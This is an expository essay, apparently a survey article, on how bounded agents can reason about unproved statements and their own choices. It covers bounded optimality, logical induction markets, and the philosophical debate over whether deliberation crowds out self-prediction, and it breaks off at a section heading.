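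Lloyd's lunches were easy to predict. For years he and his wife ate at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. He could have made the same prediction by remembering his previous visits, without simulating his thoughts about the menu. Similarly, if a program calculated a million digits of pi, ignored them and answered "yes", anyone who read its last line could predict the answer at once.

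It is harder to tell whether most decisions allow such shortcuts. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that human behaviour is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can find out what it will be without following the process in nearly full detail. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that Wolfram gave no exact definition, and that it is unclear how many processes satisfy a later formal one. They conjecture, but could not prove, that a general-purpose computer can reproduce the output of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation, with exceptions such as programs that contain obvious inefficiencies. It is reasonable to expect that many difficult decisions have no shortcut, but the diagonal argument does not prove this.

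### Deciding how long to think

An agent that cannot finish its calculations has to stop somewhere. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that it should take the time and effort of thinking into account when it chooses. He called ordinary maximisation of expected utility "type I" rationality and maximisation that accounts for this time and effort "type II".

Suppose a traveller is choosing between two hotels while a taxi waits at $1 a minute. Ten more minutes of thought are worthwhile only if they improve the choice by more than $10 on average. But estimating the improvement also takes time, so the traveller has to decide whether to make the estimate, and that decision takes thought as well. The economist Barton Lipman titled a 1991 paper on this problem *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*.

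Russell and Subramanian think that choosing the best course of deliberation is often harder than the original problem. In chess, a type II rational player would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it could find within the time limit. Identifying those positions could take far longer than examining them. I. J. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for chess programs instead, but it was far from optimal.

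A traveller can end this regress and act by following a habit, such as never spending more than five minutes choosing a hotel. The regress means only that no agent can justify every step of its thinking by a previous calculation. But it makes self-prediction harder, because an agent that doesn't know when it will stop thinking may not know what it will have concluded by then.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

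Russell and Subramanian propose to stop the regress by judging the agent's whole program instead of its separate actions or thoughts. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best program for its machine and its surroundings:

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here V is the expected utility of M running program l in the set of environments **E**, including any loss from being slow. Some program can always meet this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run. The program only has to do better on average than the alternatives, so it doesn't have to prove that it is thinking for the right length of time. A crude rule for when to stop may be enough.

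"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" shows how a designer can work out the best program in advance for a simple machine, such as a mail sorter that must read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. In one example, a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds away, the best program runs the second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the third procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.21 on average. Running the first and then the second is worth 0.25, and no other program does better. The designer does this calculation once, and the machine then sorts letters without repeating it.

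Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger range of programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they do not claim to know which of these plays the best chess. They therefore also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would match the best program when its own machine is made faster by some fixed factor. One such program runs procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more seconds in turn. In their example, where the deadline is uncertain, it outperforms the best program if its machine is four times as fast. But if delay steadily reduces the value of a result and no deadline interrupts the program, someone still has to specify when a result is good enough.

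Oesterheld and colleagues object that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer. The designer must compare programs whose behaviour may require too much computation to work out, and must decide how long to spend comparing them. If something in the environment predicts the designer, the designer may also face paradoxes like the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

This objection is weaker when the designer has much more time than the machine. An engineer can spend a year on a program that has a few seconds for each letter, and that year of work is then spread over millions of letters. The objection is stronger when an agent must improve its own methods while using them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a designer who tries out different agents in a problem has already divided the world into the agent and everything else. An agent that is part of the world cannot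 make that comparison from outside.

A designer might succeed in building a bounded-optimal agent that has no view about its later choices. Russell and Subramanian do not require a bounded-optimal program to reason logically, or even to represent its own utility function. The mail sorter can work without predicting where it will send tomorrow's letters. But the tenant with the two-year lease needs an opinion about the job offer, and bounded optimality does not specify what credence to give to the result of an unfinished calculation.

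## How can an agent assign probabilities to unproved statements?

The laws of probability are too demanding for a bounded agent because they require it to be certain of every theorem. Since the 1960s, philosophers have looked for weaker laws that let an agent be unsure of a theorem but still forbid obvious mistakes, such as having a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.9 in no rain. A more recent theory, logical induction, allows almost any credences at first but requires them to improve as the agent has more time to think.

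### Weakening the laws

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) applies the laws of probability only to what the agent has worked out. The agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A if it knows that A cannot be true without B, but not if B follows from A only by a proof it has not found. A student may therefore have a credence of 0.7 in Peirce's law before finishing its truth table.

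Hacking did not require agents to draw any particular inference, not even by modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "if A then B" to B. He thought such requirements came "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". Skipper and Bjerring point out that, as a result, no consequence is so obvious that an agent has to see it. Hacking answered that a Dutch book can still show an agent to be at fault if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent does. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that such a bookmaker will miss any inconsistency the agent has missed, so people count as rational whenever they are unaware of being inconsistent.

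Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) treats a logical discovery as evidence. The agent has credences only in the sentences that matter to its current problem, including sentences of the form "A entails B". Garber treats these entailment sentences as atomic, meaning that their internal structure doesn't affect how the laws of probability apply to them. The agent can then be unsure whether A entails B and update when it finds out.

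Garber wanted to explain how a fact that scientists have known for years can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but they could still learn that the theory implied it. Suppose an astronomer has credence 0.2 in the theory, and assigns probability 0.6 to its implying the anomaly if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Learning that the theory implies the anomaly raises the astronomer's credence in it to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6.

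Garber's agent, however, must obey all the laws of probability within the chosen set of sentences. Eells pointed out that even a small language contains tautologies too complex for anyone to recognise. With 100 atomic sentences, a truth table can have 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, not because they use a restricted language.

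Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) makes probabilities relative to the resources available for deduction. The same statement can then have different probabilities for someone with a minute to think and someone with a year. But such a theory still needs a way to choose the probability of a statement that the available reasoning does not settle.

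### Four ways to limit what an agent knows

Logicians who study knowledge instead of credence have their own repairs. Halpern and Pucella compare four.

| Approach | The agent knows a statement if |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | it is on an explicit list of what the agent knows |
| Awareness | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it |
| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "yes" when given the statement |
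| Impossible worlds | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and some of these worlds may break the laws of logic |

Algorithmic knowledge is a good model of the eavesdropper who cannot factor a large number, because the algorithm can also return "?" when it cannot determine the answer. Awareness is a good model of someone who has never thought of a statement, but not of the logic student, because Peirce's law is true in every logically possible world and so, on this approach, a student who is aware of it knows it.

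The four approaches are equally powerful in the sense that, for any finite set of statements, however incoherent, each can describe an agent that knows exactly those statements. The proof for the awareness approach uses an agent that considers no world possible. Every statement is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the agent knows every statement it is aware of.

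Halpern and Pucella show that the approaches differ if the agent must consider at least one logically possible world. Under the awareness or impossible-worlds approach, everything the agent knows must then be true in that world, so it cannot know both a statement and its negation, but an agent with a list or an algorithm still can. The difference matters for credences because an agent needs worlds to divide its probability over.

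The impossible-worlds approach, which Hintikka took up in 1975, extends naturally to credences. The student with credence 0.7 in Peirce's law gives a total probability of 0.7 to worlds where the law is true and 0.3 to worlds where it is not. This leaves open which impossible worlds to allow.

### Too much logic or too little

If impossible worlds have to obey some weaker logic, the agent is omniscient about that logic, much as Garber's agent is omniscient within its own language. If the worlds can contain any statements, the agent may be certain that it is cold and wet, yet give zero credence to the statement that it is cold. Like Hacking's model, this one then fails to represent the agent's ability to reason.

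Skipper and Bjerring show that an agent required to believe only the obvious consequences of its beliefs still has to believe everything that provably follows from them. Any proof can be broken into obvious steps. Suppose a proof leads from A to B in 500 such steps. An agent that believes A has to believe the result of the first step, and therefore the result of the second, and so on until it believes B.

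Their own solution is to describe what an agent can infer instead of what it already believes. They assign each agent a number n, the most steps of reasoning it can carry out. If B follows from A within n steps, an agent with credence x in A can reason its way to a credence of at least x in B.

For example, suppose an agent gives probability 0.7 to a world that contains "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off", but not "the match is off". It gives the other 0.3 to a world that contains only "it is not raining". The agent's credence that the match is off is 0. One use of modus ponens adds "the match is off" to the first world, which raises the credence to 0.7. An agent with n = 0 cannot take this step. With a very large n, an agent can find almost any proof.

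Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that this describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory should not require particular inferences, because an agent that drew every inference within its reach would fill its mind with trivial conclusions. That is a fair answer about which inferences to draw, but an agent also needs a credence to act on before it draws them. In the example, the model gives no reason to reject the credence of 0.

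### Credences as prices

Logical induction is a theory of what probabilities an agent should assign to statements it has not yet proved. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present it as a weaker version of the Dutch book argument.

"Logical Induction" models the agent as a market that trades tickets for every sentence of a formal language. As in the Dutch book argument, a ticket is worth $1 if its sentence is true, and the agent's credence in the sentence is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the ticket. The market sets new prices each day.

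A slow but reliable prover works in the background. By day n it has proved a finite set of theorems, D_n, which grows over time. For example, D_n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The market should price sentences accurately before the prover reaches them.

The traders are programs. On day n, each one produces a rule for buying and selling based on the prices so far, and it must do so within a time limit that is some fixed polynomial in n, such as n^3. The traders can therefore run for longer each day, but their running time can't grow exponentially. Their orders must also vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in a price can make only a tiny difference to an order.

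Many tickets will not pay out for a long time, so the theory needs a way to value them in the meantime. Take every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that makes everything in D_n true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Each such assignment W gives a possible net worth for the trader on day n:

W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n)

Here T_i is the trader's total order on day i, including the cash it spent or received. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worth, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a market with computable prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

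Unlike the bookmaker in the original Dutch book argument, a trader in this market can win a thousand bets without showing that the agent is irrational. To show that, the trader needs a winning method that runs in polynomial time, risks only a limited amount and keeps working indefinitely. The definition also penalises inconsistency between sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets for A at 20 cents each and ten for B at 30 cents each, and the prover later establishes "A or B" but never A or B alone. The tickets cost $5, and at least ten of them are worth $1 each whichever sentence is true, so the trader has gained at least $5.

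### A trader and a mispriced theorem

Suppose the market prices a ticket on a theorem at 50 cents every day, and the prover proves the theorem on day 10. One trader buys a ticket every day.

After nine days, the trader has spent $4.50. The prover hasn't yet ruled out that the theorem is false, so the trader's net worth could be as low as −$4.50. On day 10, the trader buys another ticket and the proof appears. The ten tickets cost $5 and are worth $10, so the trader is $5 ahead. After 100 days it is $50 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day that the price stays the same. If the price never moves, the trader exploits the market, because its gains grow without limit and it never had more than $4.50 at risk.

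Suppose the price begins to rise on day 101, and its distance from $1 halves every day. The trader's daily gain falls to 25 cents, then 12.5 cents, and so on. These later gains add up to 50 cents, so the trader never gets more than $50.50 ahead. It makes a profit but does not exploit the market. If the price rose much more slowly, the trader might still exploit it. For example, if the price were 1/n dollars below $1 on day n, the gains would shrink every day, but their total would grow without limit.

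### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every prover of this kind, and give an algorithm that works as follows.

1. List all the polynomial-time traders. The algorithm does this by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and ignoring any program that has not produced a valid order when its time runs out.
2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, and scale down its orders whenever it might otherwise lose more than that. Include a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget, because some need to lose more than others before they begin to profit.
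3. Combine them all into a single trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), which keeps the combined losses small. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.
4. Each day, work out how the firm would respond to any list of prices, and search for a list at which it can make almost nothing.

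The last step works because orders vary continuously with prices. A rule can raise the price of everything the firm wants to buy and lower the price of everything it wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what already costs nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm tries one set of prices after another until it finds a close enough approximation, which limits the firm's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars. The firm's total gain is therefore less than $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

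### What the prices come to reflect

The proofs of most theorems about logical inductors show that a trader could exploit the market if prices lacked some desirable property. For example, the price of every sentence eventually converges, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever.

The prices also satisfy the laws of probability in the limit. The price of every theorem approaches $1, the price of every sentence that the axioms refute approaches $0, and the price of every other sentence approaches a value strictly between the two.

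Logical inductors do better than the much cruder method of pricing every sentence at $0 until a proof appears and at $1 afterwards. That method could also get theorems right in the limit, but logical inductors learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program takes an enormous time to run but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and no general proof of this exists. The sentences "on input 1, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", "on input 2, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", and so on can each be proved by running the program, but the proofs may take longer and longer.

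On day n, a trader can buy a ticket on the nth sentence if the price is below 90 cents. It then waits for the proof, collects a profit of at least 10 cents and repeats. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, the trader's profits would grow without limit. So from some day onwards, a ticket on each sentence in the series must cost at least 90 cents on that sentence's own day, however far off its proof is. The same argument works for 99 cents.

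Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

A logical inductor can learn how answers are related even if it cannot learn the answers. In the example, its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" eventually add up to about $1 for each input, so if one price rises, the others have to fall.

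Remote digits of pi may have no useful pattern to learn. Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out places where 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. Then a logical inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents while the digit remains unknown. The corresponding price for the bet on a binary digit is 50 cents, so an agent that used these prices would eventually choose the sure payment of 0.6.

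Logical inductors are also guaranteed to be calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the sentences they consider 80 per cent likely should be true. Suppose a logical inductor keeps assigning a probability of about 80 per cent to some of the sentences in an easily generated series, and the prover can settle every sentence in the series. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. The proportion might not converge, for instance if one digit of pi determines the truth of one sentence, the next digit determines that of ten sentences, and the next that of a hundred. Someone who cannot predict the digits should assign each sentence a probability of 50 per cent, but after a billion true sentences in a row, those probabilities will look far too low. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning to about the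 right value.

Logical inductors can also assign probabilities to whether a given program will eventually stop, which no program can determine in general. If an efficient method generates a series of programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to assign a high probability to each one stopping, often long before anyone could run that program to the end. If the programs never stop, it learns to assign a low probability to their stopping within any computable time limit. This is consistent with Turing's proof because the results only cover series of programs with a pattern.

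### A price that refers to itself

The algorithm that sets the prices is a program, so the formal language contains sentences about the prices. A logical inductor learns to price these sentences correctly. Suppose each day has a sentence stating that a certain ticket costs between 60 and 70 cents that day. The sentence's price will be close to $1 if the ticket's price is clearly inside that range and close to $0 if it is clearly outside, with errors that shrink over time. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove results about trust in later prices and about prices conditional on new axioms. The results about conditional prices suggest that an agent might condition on its own acts.

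The market can also price sentences that refer to their own prices. Kurt Gödel's method lets one write, for each day n, a sentence that amounts to "my price on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is true, and buyers gain 40 cents per ticket. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and sellers keep the 90 cents. Traders could exploit a market that kept straying noticeably from 80 cents, so the prices of these sentences approach 80 cents. With a threshold of p instead of 80 cents, the prices approach p.

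At exactly 80 cents the sentence is false, so a trader that knew the exact price could profit by selling. The continuity rule prevents this. A trader cannot buy at every price below 80 cents and suddenly switch to selling at 80, because its order has to pass through zero first. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from the difference. The share of these sentences that are true also returns repeatedly to about 80 per cent, so the price is a fair estimate even though it helps to determine the outcome.

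The program D from the diagonal argument, which did the opposite of what was predicted, can be adapted to the market. This version takes action 1 if the market's price for "D takes action 1 today" is below 50 cents, and action 0 otherwise. The price approaches 50 cents. The market avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have to predict a definite action, but this also means its price doesn't help anyone who needs to know which action D will take.

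### Long-run guarantees and short deadlines

None of these guarantees limits how long the prices take to become good. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we replace its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues' example is setting every price to 0 on day 23. The criterion therefore permits any credence on Friday, so it doesn't help the tenant who has to sign a lease by then.

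It is also impossible to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. We could then test whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof and, in parallel, for a price that falls outside some margin after the day computed for it. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can compute the waiting times.

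Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It tests whole lists of prices by brute force against a growing number of traders. They leave open how much faster a better algorithm's prices could converge for a given amount of computing. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that how the algorithm changes its prices is not very transparent, so a more principled account of the individual steps may be possible.

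A logical inductor also updates its prices on an ever-growing collection of sentences, whether or not anyone needs them. It therefore does not provide what Savage asked for in 1967, a theory of probability that takes the effort of thinking into account.

### What no computable method can do

Some of these limits apply to any method. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it should at least include arithmetic. A reasoner should also be able to access the theory's probabilities, ideally by computing them.

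These requirements conflict in a well-known framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, so the interesting uncertainty is all about empirical matters. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them either. If a formula could define them, another formula could pick out the arithmetical sentences with probability 1, which are exactly the true ones. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this.

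Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and proposed calling a probability function definable if a formula can define it for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language that was the reason for including arithmetic. Their alternative is based on what the axioms prove instead of what is true. A formula of arithmetic can define probabilities of this weaker kind, but still no program computes them.

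Logical induction is compatible with these results because its daily prices are computable but obey the laws of probability only approximately, and no program can compute the limit they approach. Garrabrant and colleagues also have to give up Gaifman's 1964 requirement that an agent approach certainty about a true generalisation as it sees more and more instances. No computable method can meet this requirement and also approach credences that obey the laws of probability.

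One example is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be proved from its axioms. If the claim is true, the axioms cannot prove it. For any fast-growing computable function f, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than f(n). Its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges to a value below 1.

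## Can an agent have probabilities for the choice it is making?

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in its language, including sentences about what an agent that uses those probabilities will do next. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi would not accept such a probability as the agent's own credence while the agent is still deliberating. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. This claim goes further than the diagonal argument, which shows only that no method can correctly predict every agent. If Spohn and Levi are right, no agent should assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between, however good its methods are.

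### Two versions of the thesis

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a dispute over whether someone can treat an action as a live option and also assign a probability to doing it. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that it gives them no probabilities at all. A diner choosing between red and white wine could assign a probability of 2/3 to ordering red under the weak thesis, but not under the strong one. Both theses allow the waiter to assign probabilities to what the diner will order.

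*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) argues that this weak thesis is still too strong. The diner is certain to order one wine or the other, so the prediction "red or white" has probability 1. Levi also distinguishes a probability of 0 from impossibility. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is 0. His own weak thesis therefore requires only that each option be a *serious possibility*, meaning that nothing the agent is certain of rules it out.

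The strong thesis also affects credences in outcomes that depend on the choice. Suppose a commuter is deciding whether to cycle or drive, and expects a 50 per cent chance of being late by bicycle and a 10 per cent chance by car. If their overall credence in being late is 0.2, their credence in cycling has to be 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. Since the thesis rules out a credence in cycling, it also rules out an overall credence in being late.

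### An agent that knows what it will reject

Levi's best-known argument is that an agent with credences about its present choice would have nothing left to choose. The argument is clearest for a logically omniscient agent. Suppose such an agent has to choose between A, which it values at 10, and B, which it values at 8.

1. The agent knows its own beliefs and values and draws every consequence of them, so it knows that the rational choice is A.
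2. It is certain that it will choose rationally.
3. It is therefore certain that it will not choose B.
4. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer one of its options.
5. That leaves only A, so the advice to choose the best option excludes nothing.

The same would happen in every decision, and advice about how to choose would always be empty. Levi grants that this is not a contradiction, but he thinks principles of choice should sometimes require an agent to reject an option it really has. Since he also thinks an agent with credences about its options is committed to step 2, he concludes that it should not have such credences.

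The philosopher Alan Hájek disputes several of these steps in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Rational agents need not be certain that they will choose rationally, because their evidence seldom settles whether they will. Certainty about a choice also doesn't remove the other options in the ordinary sense, since a diner who is certain that she will order the red is still able to order the white. If the two wines are equally good, the diner can let a fair coin decide, and should then have a credence of 1/2 in ordering each.

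A bounded agent can reject step 1 of the argument. Someone might be certain that they will choose the cheaper of two pension plans before they have worked out which one is cheaper. Until they finish the sums, both plans are serious possibilities, and the argument allows them a credence of 0.7 that they will choose the first. When they finish, that credence may go to 1, but by then they have nothing left to decide. The vacuity argument therefore gives a bounded agent no reason to accept the strong thesis.

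Levi could restrict the argument to ideal agents that see at once which option is best. Hájek replies that such agents do not deliberate, so the thesis would then be that "rationality crowds out deliberation". He cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1991 that deliberation, as a process of figuring out what to do, is "unnecessary for the deductively omniscient".

### Could an omniscient being deliberate?

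Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that nothing can be both omniscient and perfectly rational. His omniscient being knows every truth, not just the consequences of its beliefs, so it knows the future, including everything it will do. But a perfectly rational agent cannot deliberate about whether to do something it already knows it will do, so a being that was both could not deliberate about anything. Baker holds that a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate, and concludes that such a being is impossible.

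He argues against a theory of reasons that the philosopher Michael Smith defends. On this theory, what you have most reason to do is what an omniscient and perfectly rational version of you would do, or would advise you to do. If no such version of you is possible, the theory cannot explain what you have reason to do.

People often know what they will do because they have decided to do it, so Baker limits his argument to certainty that comes from some other source, such as a brain scan or an oracle. The philosopher David Hunt objects that believing you will do something is no reason to believe it is inevitable. Baker replies that an omniscient agent cannot rationally give up a certainty and that a perfectly coherent agent cannot decide to act against one, so once such an agent is certain that it will do A, it can no longer decide to do anything else.

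Smith's theory gives the agent no basis for setting aside its foreknowledge while it deliberates. A teacher marking essays can ignore what they know about students' musical tastes because those tastes are irrelevant to an essay's quality. But Smith's theory defines the right choice as the one a fully informed agent would make, so it has no separate standard of relevance by which the agent could decide what to ignore.

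The implications of Baker's argument are less clear for an agent that is only logically omniscient. If the agent infers its choice from its reasons, it has in effect deliberated instantly, and Baker allows an agent to know its choice that way. If it can also trace its own program step by step, as an outsider might, it has a second source of certainty, and his argument seems to apply. A bounded agent avoids the problem as long as it cannot finish the trace before it has to choose.

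### Betting on one's own action

Spohn and Levi also argue from the idea that credences are betting odds. Suppose you have to choose between A, worth 10, and B, worth 8, and someone offers you a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if you do B. You now have four options, since you can do A or B with or without the bet.

| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 8 |
| Take the bet | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 + 5 = 12 |

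The best combination is to take the bet and do B, for a total of 12, even if you were almost certain a moment ago that you would do A. If you paid 1 for a ticket that paid 5 if it rained, you would reveal a credence in rain of at least 0.2. Your bet on B shows only that you prefer a net gain of 4 to the extra 2 you would get from doing A. If the bet cost 0.2 and paid 1, the odds would be the same, but taking it and doing B would be worth only 8.8, so you would refuse the bet and do A.

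Spohn concluded in 1977 that people's readiness to bet on their own actions depends on the gain and not on the odds. If credences are betting odds, then people have no credences about their own actions.

Rabinowicz objects that the bet on B is attractive only if you are sure you will do B after taking it. If you might still do A, you could end up with 9. Spohn's argument therefore seems to depend on the certainty about one's own choice that the weak thesis rules out.

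Rabinowicz also considers a version that does not need this certainty. The offer of the bet makes you more likely to do B, so it changes the credence it was supposed to measure. But a bet today on what you will do next month also gives you a reason to do it, so this version would rule out credences about all later actions too, and Levi accepts those credences. A defender could answer that a bet on a later action can still measure a credence if we imagine that you will forget the bet before you act, while you have no time to forget a bet on an action you are choosing now.

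Levi's own version uses a bet on the better option. Suppose a bet pays 5 if you do A. Even if the bet costs 5, you lose nothing by taking it and doing A, since you still end up with the 10 you get from A. The most you would pay for the bet is therefore the full prize, so your betting odds on A correspond to a credence of 1. This gives Levi the certainty that his vacuity argument requires.

Rabinowicz replies that an agent can be willing to do A and take the bet together without being willing to take the bet on its own. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but would not want to accelerate without changing lanes. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both whether it does A and whether it takes the bet, so it never faces the bet on its own. Only someone who is not deciding whether to do A can consider the bet separately, and Levi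 agrees that such a person may have a credence in A.

Levi's answer may be right about bets, but it settles the matter only if credences have to be betting odds, which his opponents deny. Hájek, for example, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, objects that the argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Levi agrees that his conclusion depends on equating credences with betting odds. He grants that an agent could coherently have other credences about its options, but he considers them useless for deliberation.

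Rabinowicz describes a way to measure such credences. You agree to either buy or sell a bet on A at a stated price, and the other party chooses which. You have no idea which they will choose, so the agreement gives you no extra reason to do A or to avoid it. Suppose the bet pays 10 if you do A, and your credence in A is 0.7. At a price of 7, you expect to break even whether you buy or sell. At any other price, you expect to lose either by buying or by selling, so if you judge the agreement by the worse of the two, you will accept only a price of 7. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this ignorant of what the other party will do, so the method is not practical.

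### What the credences could be for

Spohn gives a simpler argument that does not involve bets. To choose well, you need to know what each action would lead to and how much you would like the result. You do not need to know how likely you are to perform the action, so a theory of choice can leave those probabilities out.

Joyce agrees that an agent's probabilities for its own choice should not count as reasons for making it. It would be a fallacy to think "I will probably do A, so I should do A". But he believes we need these probabilities to explain how deliberation causes action. On his account, you become more confident that you will decide on A as A begins to look better, and you have made your decision when you become certain of it. Your belief about what you will decide makes itself true, so it is not wishful thinking.

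Rabinowicz suggests a use that matters more to a bounded agent. You can save time by giving less thought to an option that looks unattractive and that you are unlikely to choose. This is sensible if your low credence rests on good evidence, such as having rejected similar options before. But an option may remain improbable only because you never think about it. Rabinowicz adds that a change in your credence can make an action look better or worse, which is the source of the problem of ratifiable choice.

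Some credences about a present choice also seem hard to avoid. In one of Hájek's examples, you are choosing between two university jobs when one dean raises the salary offer by $10,000. It is natural to think you are now more likely to take that job, although you have not decided. Hájek also thinks diners can judge that they are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port. A theory that forbids such judgements needs a strong argument. The argument from uselessness is not strong enough, because a credence can exist even if it is useless for one purpose.

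### Toast today and toast tomorrow

Hájek calls the strong thesis DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", and objects to the gaps it creates in an agent's credences. In the morning, you might have a credence of 1/2 that you will order red wine with dinner. According to the thesis, this credence disappears when you start thinking about the wine list and returns when you have decided. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow this, because it lets credences change only in response to evidence.

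In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that any agent that takes time to think will have such gaps. They imagine a detective, Marple, who is 75 per cent confident that the butler is guilty until she discovers new evidence at lunch. While she is working out what the evidence means, it would be misleading to say her credence is still 75 per cent, but she has not yet reached a new one.

This is a good answer to the complaint that gaps are strange, but it does not show that a bounded agent can make decisions while it has them. If Marple has to decide before tea whether to lock up the silver, she needs some credence in the butler's guilt, even a provisional one.

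Liu and Price also offer a deeper defence, based on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining, rather than examining your mind for evidence of a belief. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you consider what to do.

In their example, the owner of a guest house asks you each morning whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. After a week of wrong predictions, the owner sarcastically asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast today. You can't answer the second question separately, because from your point of view it repeats the first. While you are deliberating, you answer both by making up your mind rather than by using the evidence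 about yourself that an onlooker would use.

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce says that a deliberating agent has credences about its choice because he counts the intention it is forming as a kind of belief, and Levi disagrees because he does not. Both agree that the agent need not base its decision on evidence about what it usually does. Liu and Price also grant that a phone in your pocket could keep predicting what you will order while you deliberate. You and the phone, counted as one agent, would then have a credence about your choice, but they doubt that this combination is an agent in the sense that matters, since the phone is not responsible for what you decide.

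Transparency explains why it is odd to answer "What will you do?" with a statistic when someone is asking for a decision. It does not show that the statistic is false, or that you should ignore it when you plan around your own weaknesses.

### Resolutions that are hard to keep

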